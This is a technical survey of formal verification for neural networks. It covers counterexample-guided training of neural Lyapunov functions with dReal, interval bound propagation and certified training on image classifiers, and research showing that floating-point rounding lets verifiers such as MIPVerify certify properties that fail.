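Finding a Lyapunov function by hand is difficult for most nonlinear systems. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a network to serve as V and used dReal to search for violations of the Lyapunov conditions. They chose tanh activations because a ReLU network has no defined slope at its kinks. Their controllers were almost always linear functions of the state, so in most of these experiments only the certificate was a network. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) later used networks for both the controller and the certificate.

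The procedure is a loop:

1. Pick some random states as training data, start the controller from a standard linear design, and give V random weights.
2. Adjust the controller and V by gradient descent to reduce the *Lyapunov risk*. This is the average over the training states of max(0, −V) + max(0, rate of change of V), plus the square of V at the equilibrium.
3. Run dReal on the query: does D contain a state, outside a small ball around the equilibrium, at which V ≤ 0 or the rate of change of V is ≥ 0?
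4. If dReal returns delta-sat, add the state it found to the training data and go back to step 2.
5. If it returns unsat, stop.

The first step only produces a candidate, which is accepted only if the next query rules out a counterexample, as in the search for the constant b in the example network. The choice of δ therefore does not affect the validity of the final certificate. Researchers still use this kind of loop. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains a controller network and a Lyapunov network together on counterexamples, then trains them further to enlarge the region of attraction.

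### Why the query leaves out a ball around the equilibrium

A system in which a single variable x changes at the rate −x is stable, and V = x² is a valid Lyapunov function for it because V changes at the rate −2x². But V and its rate of change are both zero at x = 0, so a query for V ≤ 0 is satisfiable there. Excluding only x = 0 does not help a solver that works with a tolerance δ, because the condition x² > 0 weakens to x² > −δ, which x = 0 satisfies. With δ = 0.01, every x between −0.1 and 0.1 satisfies the weakened query.

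Chang and colleagues therefore add the condition that the squared distance from the equilibrium is at least ε. Suppose δ = 0.01. If ε = 0.04, the weakened condition is x² ≥ 0.03, while the weakened V ≤ 0 requires x² ≤ 0.01. No x meets both, so unsat is the only correct answer. If ε = 0.015, the weakened condition is x² ≥ 0.005, and x = 0.09 meets both conditions, making it a false counterexample. This is why they recommend a δ much smaller than ε.

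An unsat result shows that V decreases outside the excluded ball, so every path that starts in the region of attraction eventually reaches the ball. Inside the ball V may rise, and the path may leave again, but V cannot then exceed its largest value in the ball. If the equations describe the real machine, the system therefore ends up near the equilibrium and stays near it, but unsat does not show that it converges to the equilibrium. The paper calls its systems provably stable, which strictly requires a separate argument for the ball, such as one based on a linear approximation.

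Disturbances inside the ball are physically insignificant, as Chang and colleagues call them, only if the ball is small enough. For a robot made of two balanced links, they set ε to 0.01. Their formula then gives the ball a radius of 0.1, inside a verified region of radius 0.5. An error of 0.1 radians in a joint is almost 6 degrees. In their pseudocode, however, ε is the radius itself, which would make the ball ten times smaller.

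Barrier certificates mostly avoid this problem because the condition on their rate of change applies only where B = 0, and the equilibrium normally lies well inside that boundary.

### What false counterexamples do to the loop

When dReal returns a state that does not violate the conditions, the loop still adds it to the training data. Chang and colleagues point out that this cannot make the final result wrong. The state has no label marking it as a violation, and the Lyapunov risk at that state is computed from V itself.

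A spurious counterexample can waste time, however. Because V already meets the conditions at that state, the state adds nothing to the risk and leaves gradient descent nothing to correct. The next query may then return a similar state, and the loop can run indefinitely even though V is already a valid Lyapunov function. Lowering δ solves this but makes the search longer. Another remedy is to train V to meet the conditions with some margin.

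A third option is to loosen the conditions being checked, which is risky. For two of their four systems, Chang and colleagues "numerically relaxed the conditions slightly" after training to avoid numerical problems in dReal. An unsat result then proves only the relaxed conditions, and if these let V rise slowly, they don't guarantee that the system settles. Unlike dReal's built-in tolerance, which can cause only false alarms, a tolerance added by the user can therefore cause false assurance.

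### How far dReal scales

The run times in *Neural Lyapunov Control* show how quickly the cost grows. The paper gives no unit, but the numbers are presumably seconds.

| System | State variables | Training time | dReal time | Conditions relaxed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 | no |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 | no |
| Ducted fan (a hovering aircraft) | 6 | 1,455 | 51 | yes |
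| Two-link robot | 4 | 6,000 | 458 | yes |

dReal thus proved the unrelaxed conditions only for the two systems with two state variables. Checking time depends on the form of the equations as well as the number of variables, since dReal took nine times as long on the four-variable robot as on the six-variable fan. Training took far longer than checking in every case. The V networks had two layers, which is small by the standards of machine learning.

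The certificates were still better than those from older methods. Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of the standard linear design. They also ran dReal on Lyapunov functions from sum-of-squares programming, an established method that searches among polynomials, and only the pendulum's passed. Some of the failures could be false alarms, but sum-of-squares programming is known for numerical errors that leave the Lyapunov conditions slightly violated.

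### Bound propagation as an alternative

More recent work often replaces dReal with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that bounds a network's output and splits the input region wherever the bounds are too loose (branch and bound). Its developers Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, argue that solvers such as dReal scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. α,β-CROWN treats the controller, the equations of motion and V as one function, and can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) also credits this design for proofs that it describes as beyond the reach of earlier verifiers, including the one Chang and colleagues used.

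This is a good reason to expect a large speed-up over dReal, but it doesn't establish how large. Some of the gains reported for Lyapunov problems are measured against other baselines. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team states that a new framework cut the running time of Lyapunov verification by more than 50%, presumably compared with the team's own earlier version. *Hyperlyve* (2026), which divides the state space along hyperplanes, reports beating α,β-CROWN on every Lyapunov problem tested. α,β-CROWN accepts only box-shaped regions, so for this comparison each problem with p state variables had to be split into 4p smaller ones to avoid the origin.

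The two kinds of tool also differ on borderline queries. dReal returns delta-sat, whereas α,β-CROWN keeps splitting until it runs out of time and then returns "unknown". Changing the tool does not remove the difficulty at the equilibrium, where the margin shrinks to zero. The 2024 paper changed α,β-CROWN's splitting rule to cut more often there. Li and colleagues instead add a tolerance to the condition. Their example program, for a system that moves in discrete steps, checks that

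V(next state) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 10⁻⁶.

This means that V(next state) is less than 0.9·V(x) + 10⁻⁶, so V must fall whenever it is at least 10⁻⁵. The set of states with V below 10⁻⁵ serves as the excluded ball, and the system cannot leave this set once it enters. Without the term 0.1·V(x), V could rise by almost 10⁻⁶ at every step and still pass the check, which would then prove nothing about whether the system settles. Li and colleagues' introductory formula omits this term, though they note that the formula is simplified.

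### The cersyve benchmark

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a current test of such certificates, called cersyve. It has nine control tasks with two to six state variables, the same range as in the experiments of Chang and colleagues. Each task comes with two networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, one with a pre-trained safety certificate and one with a fine-tuned version. The verifier must prove that the certificate accepts only states that satisfy the safety constraint, and that the system never moves from an accepted state to a rejected one. Together these properties amount to a barrier certificate for discrete steps.

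Most other benchmarks in the competition concern small regions around individual inputs, but cersyve requires a proof over the whole state space, so even a network of 4,000 parameters is a serious test. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN won the main track, which includes cersyve, with 2,344 points, and Vibecheck came second with 2,279. dReal was not among the thirteen tools.

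The cersyve networks contain only linear layers, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and ReLUs, although some of the tasks have nonlinear dynamics. The equations of motion must therefore also enter the proof in piecewise-linear form. Another benchmark in the competition, LSNC-ReLU, explicitly replaces a quadrotor drone's true equations, which contain sines, with a small ReLU network trained to imitate its motion. Exact verification is then decidable again and needs no δ, but the proof applies to the imitation, and any error in the imitation must be bounded separately before the result applies to the drone.

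## Interval bound propagation and the networks trained for it

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN refine a much simpler method, interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one layer at a time, in about the time it takes to run the network twice. On most networks the bounds are too wide to prove anything. Training can narrow them, however, and the leading methods for producing image classifiers with deterministic robustness proofs all make some use of this.

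### The algorithm and its soundness proof

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the possible values of a layer by a box with centre c and radius r, so that neuron i lies between c_i − r_i and c_i + r_i. For an image whose pixels may each change by at most ε, c is the image itself and every entry of r is ε. A layer that multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b turns this box into one with

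new centre = W·c + b and new radius = |W|·r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. If an activation function never decreases, as is true of the ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, the algorithm simply applies it to both ends of each interval, so [l, u] becomes [σ(l), σ(u)]. It then converts the result back to a centre and a radius for the next layer.

The soundness proof is an induction over layers. The claim is that for every input in the region, the values in each layer lie inside that layer's box. This is true of the input layer by definition. Suppose it is true of some layer. Any possible list of values there equals c + d, where each entry of d is at most as large as the matching entry of r. The next weighted sums are

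W·(c + d) + b = (W·c + b) + W·d.

Entry i of W·d is the sum of the terms W_ij·d_j. Its absolute value is at most the sum of |W_ij|·r_j, which is entry i of |W|·r, so the weighted sums lie inside the new box. For the activation, l ≤ z ≤ u implies σ(l) ≤ σ(z) ≤ σ(u), so the activation values also lie within their computed bounds. The final interval therefore contains every output the network can produce in exact arithmetic.

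### Outward rounding

A computer rounds nearly every result, and a bound rounded in the wrong direction may exclude the true value. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up to a representable number. The induction is then over individual additions and multiplications instead of whole layers. If the intervals going into an operation contain the true values, the exact interval of results contains the true result, and rounding outward can only widen that interval.

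In binary32, 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 evaluates to 0 with ordinary rounding. With outward rounding, the addition gives the interval [2^24, 2^24 + 2], whose endpoints are the representable numbers nearest to the exact sum on either side. The subtraction then gives [0, 2], which is wide but contains the correct answer, 1.

The centre-and-radius form needs extra care because rounding can shift the centre slightly. One solution is to compute W·c + b twice, once rounding down and once rounding up, and to round the radius up. The lower end of the interval is then computed from the lower centre and the upper end from the higher one. The input box also needs to be rounded outward. A common choice of ε, 2/255, has no exact binary representation, so a program that rounds it down verifies a slightly smaller region than the user asked about.

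Outward rounding can turn a "holds" into an "unknown" but never the reverse. The guarantee covers the network as a function on real numbers. A deployed network also rounds its computations, so its outputs can still fall outside the interval.

### The example network and the dependency problem

For y = 3 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) on the square, IBP gives:

| Stage | Centre | Radius | Interval |
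|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 | 0 | 2 | [−2, 2] |
| each ReLU | 1 | 1 | [0, 2] |
| y | 1 | 2 | [−1, 3] |

The true range of y is [1, 3]. The property y > 0 holds with a margin of 1, but the computed lower bound is −1, so the verifier returns "unknown".

Each step in the table is as tight as possible, but combining the steps introduces error. For y to reach −1, both ReLUs would have to equal 2 at once, but the first does so only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1). Interval arithmetic treats quantities that depend on the same input as if they could vary independently, which is known as the dependency problem. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a simple example in which interval arithmetic evaluates x − x as [−1, 1] for x in [0, 1].

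The width of the interval thus depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. For example, the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1 and stays there can be written as ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) or as 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1). For x in [0, 2], interval propagation gives the exact range [0, 1] for the first form but [−1, 2] for the second, in which x appears twice. Baader and colleagues give two networks for this function, only one of which IBP can certify. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in the 2026 competition that uses this effect, rewriting existing networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify.

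### Linear relaxations

IBP would give tighter bounds if it tracked how each neuron depends on the inputs. Linear relaxations do this by bounding each neuron above and below with linear functions instead of two numbers. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced the best-known version, CROWN, which chooses the bounding lines separately for each neuron and also handles tanh, sigmoid and arctan.

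Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. The straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) then lies on or above the ReLU over the whole interval. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Substituting this twice gives

y ≥ 3 − ((x1 + x2)/2 + 1) − ((x1 − x2)/2 + 1) = 1 − x1.

The two x2 terms have cancelled, which cannot happen with intervals. Since x1 is at most 1, the lower bound on y rises from −1 to 0. This bound still does not prove the property, which requires y to be strictly positive.

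The example needs only upper lines because it subtracts both ReLUs. A network that adds a ReLU also needs a line below it, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α by gradient ascent. Because every α in this range gives a valid bound, the result is sound even if the search stops early or finds a mediocre α.

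### Branch and bound

The other remedy is to cut the region into pieces and bound each one separately. Here we cut the range of x2 into four equal strips and use plain intervals on each. In the strip where x2 lies between 0.5 and 1, x1 + x2 is at most 2 and x1 − x2 is at most 0.5, so y is at least 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. Where x2 lies between 0 and 0.5, the two maxima are 1.5 and 1, so the bound is again 0.5. The other two strips give the same bounds by symmetry. So y ≥ 0.5 on the whole square, and the verifier can return "holds".

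For strips of width w, the bound is 1 − w, so three strips would have been enough, but two give a bound of exactly 0. With the linear relaxation, two strips are enough because the bound on each half is 1/3. The direction of the cut matters more than the number of pieces. Cutting the range of x1 never helps IBP here, because the piece containing x1 = 1 still has a lower bound of −1, however thin it is.

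Branch and bound automates this. Like dReal's search, it works through a list of boxes and splits those it cannot settle, but it discards a box as soon as its lower bound is positive. It also runs the network on some points in each box and returns "violated" if any of them breaks the condition. When no boxes are left, it returns "holds".

An incomplete bounding method can become complete this way. If a continuous network satisfies y > 0 everywhere on a closed, bounded region, it does so by some positive margin. IBP's error shrinks with the boxes, so it eventually falls below that margin. This argument does not cover the requirement y ≥ 1 for the example network, whose minimum output is exactly 1. Using strips of width w proves only y ≥ 1 − w, so the procedure never ends.

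Splitting on the states of the ReLUs avoids the problem, because there are only finitely many combinations. With all the states fixed, the network is linear, and the linear bound for each of the four cases in the example is at least 1. Intervals alone would still fail, because with both ReLUs active they give −1 as before, while substitution gives y = 3 − 2·x1, which is at least 1. In general, the verifier must also restrict each case to the inputs that produce its states, and the β in α,β-CROWN stands for a method that builds these constraints into the bounds.

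For images, splitting on ReLUs is also more practical than splitting on inputs. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 input numbers, and halving the range of each would create 2^3072 boxes. A ReLU needs splitting only if its interval contains both positive and negative numbers. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, report that this is true of about 1% of neurons for the networks and perturbations usual in this field. In a large network that can still be hundreds of neurons, so many searches time out.

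### Training a network on its own bounds

Gowal and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and changed the network to suit the bounds. IBP gives an interval for the score of each class. The worst case consistent with these intervals is that the right class gets the lowest score in its interval while every other class gets the highest in its own. No single perturbation need cause all of this at once, but if the right class still wins, the network is certainly robust around that image. The training loss is

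κ · (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores).

Both parts use cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which is small when the correct class scores far above the others. The second part is an upper bound on the loss that any allowed perturbation can cause.

Gowal and colleagues reduce the dependency problem in the last layer by merging the subtraction of the class scores with that linear layer before computing any bounds. Suppose the scores of two classes are h and h − 1, where h is a neuron between 0 and 5. The first score is always higher by 1, but the separate intervals, [0, 5] and [−1, 4], overlap. With the subtraction merged into the layer, the h cancels and leaves a difference of exactly 1.

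Training on the full worst case from the start is unstable, so the schedule begins with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and gradually lowers κ, to 1/2 in their experiments, while ε grows slowly from 0 to its target. That target may be larger than the perturbation used in the final test. The slow start makes sense because an untrained network's bounds are very loose. Mao and colleagues calculate that in a two-layer linear network with random weights and 500 hidden neurons, IBP's intervals are on average about 18 times too wide, and the excess grows exponentially with depth.

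Gowal and colleagues beat the published results with the loosest relaxation, at a time when most researchers expected better guarantees to require tighter ones. For handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, they cut the share of test images without a robustness proof from 19.32% to 8.05%. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the share fell from 78.22% to 67.96% at ε = 8/255. An exact solver produced these proofs after training, with a limit of ten minutes per image, so the results do not depend on IBP's own bounds being tight enough to certify the networks.

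### Why the bounds become tight and what that costs

Mao and colleagues define tightness as the width of the smallest interval that contains all true outputs divided by the width of IBP's interval. For the example network this is 2/4, or 0.5. IBP's interval is too wide because the input x2 reaches y along two paths with opposite signs, with a total weight of −1 through the first ReLU and +1 through the second. When both ReLUs are active, the two effects cancel and y does not depend on x2, but IBP drops the minus signs and adds the sizes of the effects. Mao and colleagues prove that, for a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact if and only if all paths from any given input to any given output have the same sign.

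Cancelling paths widen the intervals and raise the worst-case loss, so gradient descent favors removing them. Mao and colleagues prove, for linear networks and under some technical assumptions, that IBP training increases tightness. But cancellation is useful in tasks such as detecting edges in an image, where a neuron subtracts one side from the other and later layers combine many such differences. If IBP is exact and no weights are zero, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the two layers' combined d-by-d matrix can be chosen freely. For d = 100, that is 199 of 10,000 signs. A network this constrained can represent far fewer patterns, which helps explain its lower accuracy on unperturbed images.

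Later methods relax the constraint by mixing in an adversarial loss, which is computed from an attack. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the image within the allowed range to increase the loss. An attack can miss the worst perturbation. Gowal and colleagues show a digit 8 on which 200 PGD steps with ten restarts found no error, though an exhaustive search found a perturbation that made the network classify it as a 2. The adversarial loss therefore underestimates the worst-case loss, while the interval loss overestimates it, and a mixture can be closer to the true value than either.

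Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the two main versions. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average, α times the interval loss plus 1 − α times the adversarial loss. SABR uses PGD to find a bad point and then propagates a small box around it, instead of the full box around the image. Mao and colleagues compared these approaches on one four-layer network for CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust:

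| Training | ε | Standard accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not given |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| PGD only | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not given |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

When a network is trained with PGD alone, IBP's intervals are hundreds of times too wide, so the network may well be robust on many images, but IBP cannot prove it. At 2/255, SABR training gives higher standard and certified accuracy than IBP training despite much looser bounds, so a small perturbation evidently doesn't require near-perfect tightness. At 8/255, SABR's advantage in certified accuracy almost disappears.

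Neither SABR's loss nor MTL-IBP's is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. A separate sound verifier checks the finished network, as dReal checks a candidate Lyapunov function, so errors in training can lower certified accuracy but cannot produce a false certificate.

Researchers still only partly understand why plain intervals work better in training than tighter relaxations. Mao and colleagues cite an explanation from earlier work, that tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise with gradient descent.

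### Certified accuracy in 2026

The 2026 competition included a benchmark built from six networks that Konstantin Kaulen had trained with MTL-IBP. Before the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report the results. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and TinyImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 classes.

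| Data and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

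Of the 60,000 searches, 2,994 timed out, so the results cannot show which of the first two networks is more robust. If all the timeouts are robust cases that the verifier failed to prove, the true robust accuracy is 72.62% for the standard network and 74.61% for the wide one. If none are, it is 66.04% for the standard network and 60.28% for the wide one. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network.

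Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Networks trained for a guarantee at 8/255 are nearly 40 percentage points less accurate, and the guarantee still covers only about a third of the images. Certified accuracy at this radius has risen by only about three and a half points in eight years, from the 32.04% implied by the figures of Gowal and colleagues.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos suspected that some of the published progress came from differences in tuning. Each method has settings that trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers report one hand-picked compromise. They gave every method the same budget of 300 training runs per benchmark, searched its settings automatically and kept every result that no other run beat on both measures. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised plain IBP from 66.84% standard and 52.85% certified accuracy, the figures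 from a 2021 paper, to 71.40% and 55.54%. SABR rose from 79.24% and 62.84% to 81.96% and 64.11%, so the newer methods keep an advantage at small radii even with equal tuning. One reason for the gains in plain IBP was the gradual change in κ, which later researchers had dropped as unnecessary.

At 8/255, the advantage mostly disappeared. Plain IBP reached 52.59% standard and 35.09% certified accuracy, while one of the best MTL-IBP networks had 55.29% and 34.49%. Training runs with different random seeds varied by up to half a point, so some published improvements at this radius are within that variation. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, plain IBP reached 94.00% and matched all the newer methods.

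Kaulen and colleagues also tested the effect of choosing settings by their results on the test images, a practice they had followed for comparability but call clearly problematic. When they used separate validation images for CIFAR-10 instead, almost all the results were worse. The published percentages therefore overestimate how many new images the same network would be certified on. The individual certificates are still valid, since a proof about one image holds regardless of how the researcher chose the network.

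Long timeouts mattered less. Cutting the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 did not change the comparison between methods, and for MTL-IBP at 2/255 it reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. Kaulen and colleagues would rather train networks to be quick to verify than have verifiers spend ever longer on the last few images.

### What intervals can and cannot prove

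These modest percentages could reflect a limit of interval arithmetic or the difficulty of finding the right network. Baader and colleagues proved in 2019 that suitable networks exist. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network for which IBP, applied to any box in the region, gives lower and upper bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. The proof cuts the graph of f into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps whose interval bounds cannot exceed the height of the slice. Only a few slices near the minimum and maximum can then add error, so the total stays below δ.

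Since a trained network is a continuous function, there must be another network that behaves almost identically and that IBP can analyse almost exactly. This second network may be enormous, because the number of bumps used to build it grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a result that seems to contradict their 2019 one. Their example has one input and three points, with −2 and 2 in the negative class and 0 in the positive class. Adjacent points are 2 apart, so a classifier with one hidden layer can classify all three correctly and be robust around each of them for every radius below 1. But no ReLU network of any size or shape lets IBP prove robustness for all these radii.

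The argument uses a general theorem. If a ReLU network gives the same output v at two different inputs, then IBP's output interval contains v for some box strictly inside the one those inputs span. A classifier that is robust for all radii below 1 must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity its output is exactly 0 at both −1 and 1. By the theorem, the IBP bounds for some interval strictly between −1 and 1 contain 0. IBP therefore cannot prove that the output is positive on that interval, so there is a radius below 1 at which it fails to prove robustness.

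The two results are compatible because only the first allows an error of δ. The function f(x) = 1 − |x| has the right sign at all three points, and its minimum on the interval from −ε to ε is 1 − ε. A network from the first theorem with δ = 0.01 has an IBP lower bound of at least 0.99 − ε on that interval, which is positive for every ε below 0.99. The same calculation works around the other two points. A radius of 0.995 requires another network with a smaller δ. For every fixed radius below 1, there is a network that IBP can certify, but no single network works for all of these radii. The difficulty arises only as the margin shrinks to zero, where delta-decision procedures also lose precision.

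Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for the gap between certified and standard accuracy. That seems doubtful, because the benchmarks fix a radius in advance and don't require proofs up to the point where two classes touch. Their second theorem applies to fixed radii, but only to networks with one hidden layer. IBP cannot prove any such network robust at radius α on a set of ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points spaced 2 apart with alternating classes. At α = 0.5, nine points are too many. This is a good argument for using deeper networks, which is already standard practice.

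Tighter relaxations remove some of these limits but not all. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, show that tighter relaxations allow exact analysis of more functions of one variable. But for some convex functions of several variables, no ReLU network that computes the function can be analyzed exactly, even with the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately. All of these limits apply to a single pass over the region, so they do not bind a verifier that splits the region, as α,β-CROWN does.

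Finding a certifiable network is the harder problem. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the existence theorem to most activation functions in use, then proves that no efficient construction is possible under standard assumptions. If any network could be efficiently turned into a nearly equivalent one with tight intervals, a single IBP pass over the new network would give the approximate range of the original. But for outputs between 0 and 1, estimating that range to within any error below 1/2 is NP-hard. Guessing the midpoint always achieves an error of at most 1/2.

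Worst-case hardness does not mean that training fails on typical data. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that for a wide enough network with one hidden layer and a small enough radius, IBP training very probably ends with every training example certified. But the largest radius their proof allows shrinks at least as fast as 1/n³, where n is the number of training examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples, so the permitted radius is presumably far below 8/255, and the proof gives no guarantee for larger radii, however wide the network is.

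## False guarantees caused by rounding in the verifier's own computation

Outward rounding keeps interval bounds sound on a computer, but many verifiers don't use it. Their developers prove a method correct for real numbers, then write a program that uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic or hands the problem to an optimisation solver that does. Between 2020 and 2022, several research groups showed that such programs can report that a property holds when it doesn't. Most ordinary networks never triggered these errors, but people who looked for them found them quickly.

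### Where the errors enter

The best-studied case is MIPVerify, the verifier that Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake tested on handwritten digits. It turns the query into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input z, which lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and output r. MIPVerify adds a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

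r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

The constraints force r to equal z when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly. A solver such as Gurobi then looks for the permitted input at which the correct class has the smallest lead over the others. If that lead is positive, MIPVerify returns "holds".

Errors can enter before the solver starts, because the constraints contain l and u. MIPVerify computes these bounds with interval arithmetic and then tightens them by solving smaller optimisation problems. In the example network, x1 + x2 has the upper bound u = 2. Since r is at least z and at most u, the constraints keep z from exceeding u. If rounding lowered u to 1.999, the constraints would exclude the corner of the square where x1 + x2 is greater than 1.999, and the solver would miss any counterexample there. If the computed u were zero or less, MIPVerify would treat the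 ReLU as always off and replace it with the constant 0.

The solver adds errors of its own. By default, Gurobi accepts a point that violates a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶ and accepts a value for an integer variable if it is within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number. These tolerances alone act much like dReal's δ. They let in extra points, which can cause a false alarm but not a false assurance. But the solver also stops improving a solution once the remaining gains fall below a tolerance, so the minimum it reports may be slightly too high. And it discards branches of the search using bounds computed with ordinary rounding, which can err in either direction. dReal is designed so that every error falls on the side of delta-sat. General-purpose solvers offer no such guarantee, presumably because most of their customers use them for work such as planning factories and timetables, where errors this small don't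 matter.

### Images at the edge of provable robustness

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to search systematically for ways to produce false answers of this kind. Earlier researchers had noticed that MIPVerify and another verifier, Reluplex, were occasionally wrong on large benchmarks.

Jia and Rinard trained one small network on handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10, and for each picked 32 test images that MIPVerify had proved robust. An error in the seventh decimal place does not matter if the correct class leads by a wide margin, so they darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. Then they took the nearby image that the verifier found closest to being misclassified and made tiny random changes to it, staying within the permitted distance, until the network misclassified it or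 the search ended.

Whether the network misclassifies an image this close to the boundary depends on how the computer adds up its sums. Jia and Rinard therefore tested five implementations of the convolution layers, all available through the PyTorch library. With 64 images, this made 320 cases. In 82 of them they found a counterexample to a property that MIPVerify had reported as proved:

| Implementation | Digits (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
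|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |
| Total | 16 of 160 | 66 of 160 |

The Winograd algorithm runs faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and it accounts for 32 of the 82 counterexamples. Many of the failed searches started from an image with a relatively large margin, either because MIPVerify had timed out before finding one with a smaller margin or because its arithmetic differed from the network's. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the starting margin was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. In 18 of these, no search was needed because the network already misclassified the image that MIPVerify had supplied.

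Jia and Rinard chose the images to be as fragile as possible, so the figure of 82 in 320 is not an error rate for ordinary use. It also reflects rounding in both MIPVerify and the network implementation, because each counterexample is a disagreement between the verifier and one particular implementation.

On the same images, CROWN, the verifier based on linear relaxations, proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the 32 darkened ones, whereas MIPVerify returned "holds" for all 64. CROWN's lower bound is usually well below the network's true minimum, so when the bound is positive, the true minimum is usually positive by a wider margin, which leaves room for small rounding errors. CROWN's loose bounds often make it return "unknown", but they also happen to protect it from false guarantees.

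This protection depends on the network. A linear relaxation is loose only at ReLUs that could be either on or off. If every ReLU stays in one state throughout the region, the network is linear there, and CROWN's bound is exact apart from rounding. Jia and Rinard built a small network with this property and placed its true worst case exactly at the decision threshold. CROWN returned "holds", but they found counterexamples in all five implementations. Such a network would not arise by accident, but a supplier who wanted an unsafe network to pass inspection could build one.

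### A network designed to pass verification

Such a supplier could do much more damage than moving a few borderline images across the boundary. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks whose real behaviour was almost unrelated to what the verifier proved.

One attack on MIPVerify exploits the fact that 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 in binary64 unless the 1 is added last. The attack uses a network in which one neuron computes a sum of this kind, adding the small term last. MIPVerify passes the sum to a solver, which may rearrange it. If the solver adds the small term to a large one first, the small term is lost to rounding. The solver then treats the neuron as always off and ignores everything the neuron can cause. The error is in the verifier alone, because the network computes the same value here as it would with exact real numbers.

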